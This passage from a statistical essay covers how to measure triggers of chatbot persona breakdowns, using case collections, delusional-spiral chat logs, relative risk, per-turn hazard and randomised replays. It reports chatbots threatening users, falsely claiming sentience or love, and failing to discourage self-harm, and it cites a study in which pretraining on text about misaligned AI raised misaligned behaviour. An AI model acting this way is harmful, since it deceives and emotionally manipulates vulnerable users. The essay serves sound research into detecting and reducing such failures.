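OpenAI and Anthropic hold the conversations and run the judges. Outsiders can read the registered GPT-5.4 forecasts and confirm when the researchers filed them, but they cannot recount the outcomes. To their credit, Williams and colleagues disclosed that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates into the registration as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that made their method look better. An outsider without the private data would have had little chance of finding it.

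Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they gave to Claude as a judge, so anyone can apply the same definitions to other conversations. Anyone can also replay WildChat conversations with another company's chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers, but they used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. They could check WildChat's accuracy against real use only for OpenAI. It may be less accurate for other companies because it consists of old conversations with OpenAI's models.

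Anthropic has tried a more promising arrangement. Outside partners set up their own analyses and tested them on WildChat, and Anthropic then ran each one on about 250,000 Claude conversations. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the set-ups first, but the company writes that it did not steer the partners towards flattering results. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic to run the analyses properly, but a partner could use this arrangement to count unrequested threats, insults and despair directly. If the partner found none in 250,000 conversations, and the judge reliably noticed them, the rate would probably be below one in 83,000.

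## What the cases can show about shared triggers

A trigger is a feature of the conversation or the system that makes a breakdown more likely. In the public cases, chatbots turn hostile or declare their love after users contradict them, ask about their feelings or talk to them for hours. These may be triggers, but people do the same things with chatbots all the time, and a collection of breakdowns doesn't show how often they do them without any trouble.

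### From a share of cases to a relative risk

Suppose a researcher reads 50 public breakdowns and finds a factual dispute, like the one over the *Avatar* film, in 15 of them. (These numbers are invented.) Factual disputes then appear in 30% of the breakdowns, but the chance of a breakdown when a user disputes a fact could still be one in a million, because the 50 cases leave out every dispute that ended without a breakdown.

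To find out whether disputes are a trigger, the researcher needs the relative risk, which is the chance of a breakdown in conversations with a dispute divided by the chance in conversations without one. Bayes' rule gives

$$RR=\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(B\mid \text{no }D)}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Here *B* is a breakdown, *D* is a dispute, *c* is the share of breakdowns that contain a dispute, and *q* is the share of all conversations that contain one. We can calculate *c* from the cases, but we need data from ordinary use to estimate *q*. The table keeps *c* at 30% and varies *q*.

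| Share of all conversations with a dispute | Relative risk if disputes do not affect publicity | Relative risk if a dispute triples a breakdown's chance of becoming public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 14 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The same 15 disputes could therefore mean that arguing with a chatbot multiplies the risk by 42, has no effect, or makes a breakdown less likely.

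Collecting more cases would not help much. With 15 disputes in 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about 18% to 45%. If 10% of all conversations contain a dispute, the relative risk is between 2 and 7. That range is wide, but not knowing whether *q* is 1% or 30% adds far more uncertainty. The researcher would learn more by counting disputes in a few thousand ordinary conversations.

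The last column adjusts for publicity. A dispute over a simple fact makes a good screenshot because readers can see at once that the chatbot is wrong. If a dispute makes a breakdown only 1.2 times as likely to pass each of the six steps to a database entry, the breakdown is about three times as likely to end up in the database (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). The researcher should then divide the apparent relative risk by three. At a base rate of 10%, most of the apparent effect disappears.

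The researcher also has to count disputes in the same way in both groups. Someone who knows that a conversation ended in threats may call a mild correction a dispute, so the people counting should not see the ending. They should also ignore disputes that begin after the first bad reply, since a hostile chatbot can cause disputes. The researcher should choose the feature in advance, because testing 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one "trigger" even if none has any effect.

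### Long sessions and the risk per turn

Session length has been a leading suspected trigger since Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions for Bing's behaviour. But long sessions would contain more breakdowns even if the risk per turn stayed constant. For example, if every turn carries an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one breakdown, given by 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 0.5% in a conversation of 5 turns and 4.9% in one of 50.

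Suppose every turn carries the same risk of a breakdown, and 90% of conversations have 5 turns while the other 10% have 50. The long conversations would make up 52% of those with a breakdown, because they contain 53% of all the turns. A researcher who compared conversations rather than turns would wrongly conclude that length is a powerful trigger.

The timing of a breakdown can mislead in the same way. If the risk were the same at every turn, about 69% of first breakdowns in the 50-turn sessions would happen after turn 15, because most of the turns come after that point. Microsoft's observation about sessions of 15 or more questions would therefore be consistent with a constant risk.

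To show that length itself matters, a researcher would need the risk at each turn:

$$h_t=\frac{d_t}{n_t}$$

Here *d* is the number of conversations whose first breakdown came at turn *t*, and *n* is the number that reached turn *t* without one. Public cases are a small, biased sample of the conversations counted in *d*, and they provide no information about *n*. Suppose there were 1,000 first breakdowns at turn 5 and only 100 at turn 50. If *n* was a million at turn 5 and 20,000 at turn 50, the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though the number of first breakdowns fell by 90%.

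Even a rising risk per turn might not be due to length, because the people who have long conversations differ from those who have short ones. Suppose the risk of a breakdown is 0.02% at every turn in practical conversations and 0.2% in emotional ones. If emotional conversations make up 10% of those that reach turn 5 but 80% of those that reach turn 50, the average risk rises more than fourfold, from 0.038% to 0.164%, though no conversation became riskier as it went on. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to compare conversations of the same kind or change the length experimentally.

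Researchers have measured this sort of risk in artificial tests, where they can record every run, including those that go well. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment for AI agents. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the risk of giving in stayed flat for some models and spiked early for others, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Taking the small reward is not a persona breakdown, but the results are a good reason not to assume that every model gets riskier with time.

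Two conversations of the same length can also carry very different risks. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured how long models stay consistent under repeated adversarial prompting. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift typically failed after a little over four rounds, while those in the low-risk group lasted about eight or longer. The estimated risk per round was 1.9 to 2.7 times as high in the high-drift group, depending on the statistical method.

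The best evidence that earlier conversation can raise the risk comes from tests that replay real conversations. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues gave a model passages from these conversations, with or without the messages before them. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two rates may not cover exactly the same conversations, because not every conversation had 350 earlier messages.

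The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the context's length from the effect of how often the original chatbot had already behaved badly in it. They estimated that an extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and the rate of romantic or friendly attachment by about six. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

This is evidence that the risk of some kinds of bad reply rises as messages are added, at least in these conversations. But the added messages came from people who reported psychological harm, and 350 messages about tax returns might have had no such effect. The researchers could test this by replacing the earlier messages with neutral text of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did for coding sessions.

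Bing's turn cap also doesn't show whether long sessions make each turn riskier. Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, so a user could have ten short sessions instead of one long one. If every turn carried a 0.1% risk of a breakdown, the chance of a breakdown in any one session would fall from 4.9% over 50 turns to 0.5% over five, but the chance over the whole day would still be 4.9%. If the risk per turn rose during long sessions, the cap would lower the daily chance as well.

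Microsoft published no figures for breakdowns per turn before and after the cap. Any drop in that rate could also have come from its other changes to Bing that month.

### What the logs of 19 users show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by some of the researchers who later built DelusionEval, is one of the most detailed attempts to find patterns in troubled conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots often claimed to be sentient or in love. Their developers presumably did not intend this, so many of these conversations contain persona breakdowns or something close to them.

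The researchers advertised for chat logs from September 2025 to January 2026. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them, and journalists referred some participants. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 logs contain delusions because of how they were selected, which isn't a finding about chatbot users.

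The logs contain 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. Two users supplied 48% of the messages, so a percentage of messages can largely reflect their habits.

The researchers drew up 28 codes to describe the messages, such as "the chatbot expresses romantic interest" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each message from 0 to 10 for each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least seven, or nine for some codes, counted as a match. Human raters then checked 560 of the judgements without seeing the model's answers.

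The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the judge and the human majority. Both scores are moderate, but agreement varied widely between codes. The human majority confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the judge coded as the chatbot claiming sentience and 11 of the 12 it coded as expressing romantic interest, but only 1 of the 6 it coded as expressing friendship. The results on sentience and romance are therefore among the more reliable, although the raters checked only 20 messages per code.

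The most interesting result concerns conversation length. For each code, the researchers fitted the regression

$$\log(\text{messages remaining})=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2f+\varepsilon$$

where *x* is 1 if a message matches the code and 0 if it does not, *f* is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and *ε* is the error. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also predicted a longer conversation, apparently by more than 50%.

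This does not show that romance kept the conversation going, because the fraction *f* depends on how long the conversation eventually became. If the total length is *L*, the number of messages remaining is *L*(1 − *f*), so comparing two messages at the same fraction amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. A declaration of love halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while a homework question halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. The regression would link romance with length even if people only became romantic after they had been talking for a long time.

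A better test would compare messages at the same turn number from the same user. The researchers say in their abstract that these topics could "promote or result from user over-engagement". But in the conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations, which goes beyond their evidence.

In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These comparisons are possible because the logs, unlike screenshots, provide a base rate. The behaviours tend to occur together, but the user's romantic message did not necessarily cause the chatbot's reply, because both could be part of a romantic roleplay that was already under way.

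The logs cannot show whether claims of love or sentience made harm more likely, because they include no comparison users. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The average user exchanged more than 20,000 messages with a chatbot. If a chatbot made such a claim once in 2,000 replies, someone who received 10,000 replies would have a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one. Nearly all heavy users who came to no harm might therefore have seen one too.

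The frequency of the claims is harder to dismiss. The judge found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, far more than would be expected in chats about recipes and spreadsheets. But people who enjoy science fiction or romantic roleplay might see such claims just as often without coming to believe them, so the comparison group should include users like these, with a similar number of messages.

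*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. For one of its two data sources, 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks, and the 386 transcripts were collected whether or not anything went wrong. An LLM judge classified every turn, labelling the user's and the chatbot's turns in separate passes so that one set of labels would not influence the other. The study found that over the four weeks the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

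A study like this could show how often ordinary users discuss love or sentience with a chatbot, which is the missing *q*. But 110 people would be far too few to measure the rate of a rare breakdown.

### Copied prompts and later models

The calculations so far treat each case as a separate piece of evidence, but users copy one another's prompts. For example, the emoji prompt that drew abuse from Copilot was circulating when Colin Fraser and a Reddit user tried it, so their cases are not independent discoveries.

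If all 15 disputes in the researcher's collection came from people who had read the same viral post and tried the same argument, the 50 cases would have only 36 separate origins, one of them a dispute. The share of disputes would fall from 30% to about 3%. If 10% of ordinary conversations contain a dispute, the estimated relative risk would fall from 3.9 to about 0.26. That estimate would depend on a single event, so the researcher could conclude almost nothing from it.

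Partial copying also reduces the evidence. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and cases in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth roughly this many independent cases:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Fifty cases in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, provide about as much information as 12 independent cases. Copied prompts can still be useful as informal attempts to reproduce a breakdown if people also report the attempts that failed, which they rarely do.

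Cases from one product also share many features that their users did not choose. The Bing breakdowns of February 2023 all involved the same company, much the same hidden instructions and probably closely related models. For testing whether one of those instructions was a trigger, 50 Bing cases are closer to one observation than to 50 separate ones.

Cases from different companies and years may even be related. People have written a lot about Sydney online since 2023, and developers train models on web text. A later chatbot that calls itself Sydney or begs its user not to leave may be repeating a story it learned in training.

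*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental support for this sort of influence. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

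The models were small by current standards, and the researchers deliberately increased the share of such documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much ordinary coverage of Sydney affected any commercial chatbot. But it makes such influence plausible enough that a resemblance between an old case and a new one is weak evidence of a shared trigger. If questions about a chatbot's feelings led to declarations of love in 2023 and again in another company's model in 2026, such questions might have this effect on language models in general, or the second model might have learned how Kevin Roose's conversation went.

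We could tell these explanations apart by putting the same questions to models whose training data ended before February 2023. Deepa Gupta's complaint from November 2022 suggests that Sydney's scolding didn't depend on its later fame.

### Comparing breakdowns with ordinary conversations

For each breakdown, a researcher could pick several ordinary conversations that used the same model version in the same week and reached the same turn without trouble. The researcher would then look for disputes in the breakdown and in the ordinary conversations, but only up to that turn. This controls for session length, because each breakdown is compared only with conversations that had lasted equally long.

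Suppose 60 of 200 breakdowns contain a dispute, and so do 120 of 800 ordinary conversations. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{60/140}{120/680}\approx 2.4$$

Since breakdowns are rare, this closely approximates the relative risk. Disputes would be associated with more than twice the usual risk of a breakdown at a given turn. They might still not cause the breakdowns, since people who argue with chatbots may also be ruder or more inclined to test them. The researcher can also match conversations on rudeness, but not on an unrecorded motive such as wanting to test the chatbot.

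This design requires a large random sample of production traffic. The breakdowns should come from a search of that traffic, because taking them from the news would bring back the publicity bias. People would also have to check the LLM judge's flags, since most flags for a very rare behaviour may be wrong. Normally only the developer has the data, but outside partners could design the analysis and have the company run it, as in Anthropic's arrangement.

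### Comparing turns within one conversation

A researcher can also compare the turn just before a breakdown with an earlier turn from the same conversation. The user, the stored memory and usually the system prompt are then the same for both turns. Suppose a researcher checks 100 conversations for disputes. In 32, a dispute appears only at the turn before the breakdown. In 8, it appears only at a randomly chosen earlier turn, and in 60 it appears at both turns or neither. Those 60 show no difference between the turns, so the estimated relative risk is 32 divided by 8, or 4.

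Comparing the turns just before a breakdown with earlier turns in the same conversation requires only full transcripts, so outsiders could try it with public cases. But later turns would contain more disputes anyway, because users rarely dispute anything before the chatbot has made a claim. A set of ordinary conversations would show how large this difference is. The method also can't test anything that stays the same throughout a conversation, such as the system prompt.

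Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, applied a more elaborate version of this idea to logs from 19 users, some of whom came through the same support group and others through media contacts. They modelled how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages would be delusional. The user's messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the largest overall and took about two and a half turns to halve. On average, it raised the odds of another delusional message about threefold.

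This fits the idea that one bad reply makes the next more likely, as in the quarrel about the *Avatar* film. But a long discussion of a delusional subject would also produce one delusional message after another, even if no message influenced the next. The LLM judge may have added to the apparent effect. It read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional message could have affected how it labelled the ones that followed. Mehta and colleagues warn that the order of events is necessary but not sufficient to establish a cause.

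### Randomised replays

In a randomised replay, the researcher takes a real conversation up to a certain point and adds one of two messages at random, such as a correction or a neutral remark of the same length. The model replies many times to each version. If the corrections produce more hostile replies, they caused the difference, because chance determined which message the model received. xAI applied the same principle when it tested Grok by removing individual lines from its instructions.

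The number of runs needed depends on how rare the breakdown is. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2%, a researcher needs about 23,500 replies to each version. For an increase from 10% to 20%, about 200 are enough. Using only conversations that have already nearly gone wrong would reduce the number needed, but a trigger that works in those may do nothing in an ordinary chat.

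A researcher testing a deployed chatbot needs the exact model version, system prompt, stored memory and retrieved pages. Outsiders can run the experiment on models with downloadable weights, but the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot. Testing triggers that work slowly would also require a simulated user to continue the conversation, or volunteers who know the risks.

### Staggered prompt changes

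A developer that plans to change its system prompt could introduce the change for randomly chosen groups of users on different dates. Suppose that groups *A* and *B* both start with 10 breakdowns per 100,000 replies. Group *A* gets the new prompt, and a week later its rate is 6. Group *B* still has the old prompt, but its rate has fallen to 9 because fewer people are trying to provoke the chatbot. The estimated effect of the new prompt is

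$$(6-10)-(9-10)=-3$$

A simple before-and-after comparison of group *A* would have given −4, because it would have counted the loss of interest as an effect of the prompt. Microsoft could have created a comparison group in 2023 by giving half of its testers the five-turn cap a week before the others. The other changes to Bing would have affected both halves, so a difference between them would have been good evidence about the cap.

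Detecting a fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000 takes about 1.5 million replies in each group, and more if breakdowns cluster in the same conversations. That is a small number for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The developer would also have to use the same LLM judge throughout, without telling it which group a reply came from. The developer could let outsiders check the result by publishing the dates and the number of replies and breakdowns in each group, without releasing any private conversations.
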